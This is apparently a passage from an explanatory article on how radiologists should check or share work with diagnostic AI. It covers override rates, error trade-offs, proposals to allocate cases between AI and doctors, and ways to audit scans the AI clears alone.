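Kottler would also monitor how often each radiologist agrees with the AI, and would talk to anyone who accepts 99 of 100 results from an AI that is only 95% accurate. Monitoring could reveal a radiologist who has stopped checking its answers, but the AI's error rate is a poor target for the override rate. With a d-prime of 1.9, a radiologist who overrode 5% of this AI's answers would correct about 24 errors per 1,000 scans and introduce about 25 new ones. One who overrode 1% would correct about 8 and introduce 2. A radiologist who accepts 99 of 100 results may therefore be doing the job well, and the only way to tell is to check which results they rejected.

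### The case for dividing the work

The other response is to stop asking experts to judge every answer an AI gives. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol proposed this for radiology in a 2025 editorial. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). They suggest three arrangements:

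- The AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- The hospital allocates cases, with the AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others alone, and both working on the rest.

The first two only partly avoid the problem of distrust. A radiologist who reads an AI's summary still has to decide whether to believe it, and may not notice if the summary leaves out an operation. To check for omissions, radiologists would need access to the original records, as the child-protection workers in Allegheny County had.

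Allocating each case to either the AI or an expert changes more, because on many cases nobody has to decide whether to override the AI. The evidence so far favours allocation for very accurate systems. Agarwal and colleagues' calculations for chest X-rays mostly gave each case to either the AI or a radiologist, and in the lung pathology trial, the pathologists made results worse on cases where the AI was fairly confident. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments that divided a task between people and an AI had better results than those that did not. That comparison is exploratory, since the experiments may also differ in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain could easily have been chance.

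Before the trial with eight pathologists, Guo and colleagues tested a cautious form of allocation on the records of new patients. When the lung AI was confident that tissue was cancerous, one pathologist would still sign the diagnosis, but a second would not need to review it. Under this rule, 83% of the samples taken during operations would have skipped the second review, with about two mistakes among 225. The researchers fixed the acceptable error rate in advance but chose the confidence cutoff using the same patients, so the results would probably be a little worse for other patients.

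Dividing the cases could also help experts keep their skills, because they would still read some scans without AI. But they might see mainly difficult scans and lose their sense of what a normal one looks like. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to run pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patient outcomes, and suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use.

A pilot would also need a way to find the AI's errors, since no radiologist would see the scans it wrongly cleared alone. A hospital could ask radiologists to read a random sample of all the scans the AI cleared alone, without telling them its answer, which would also give them practice. The sample would have to be large because an accurate AI rarely clears a scan wrongly.
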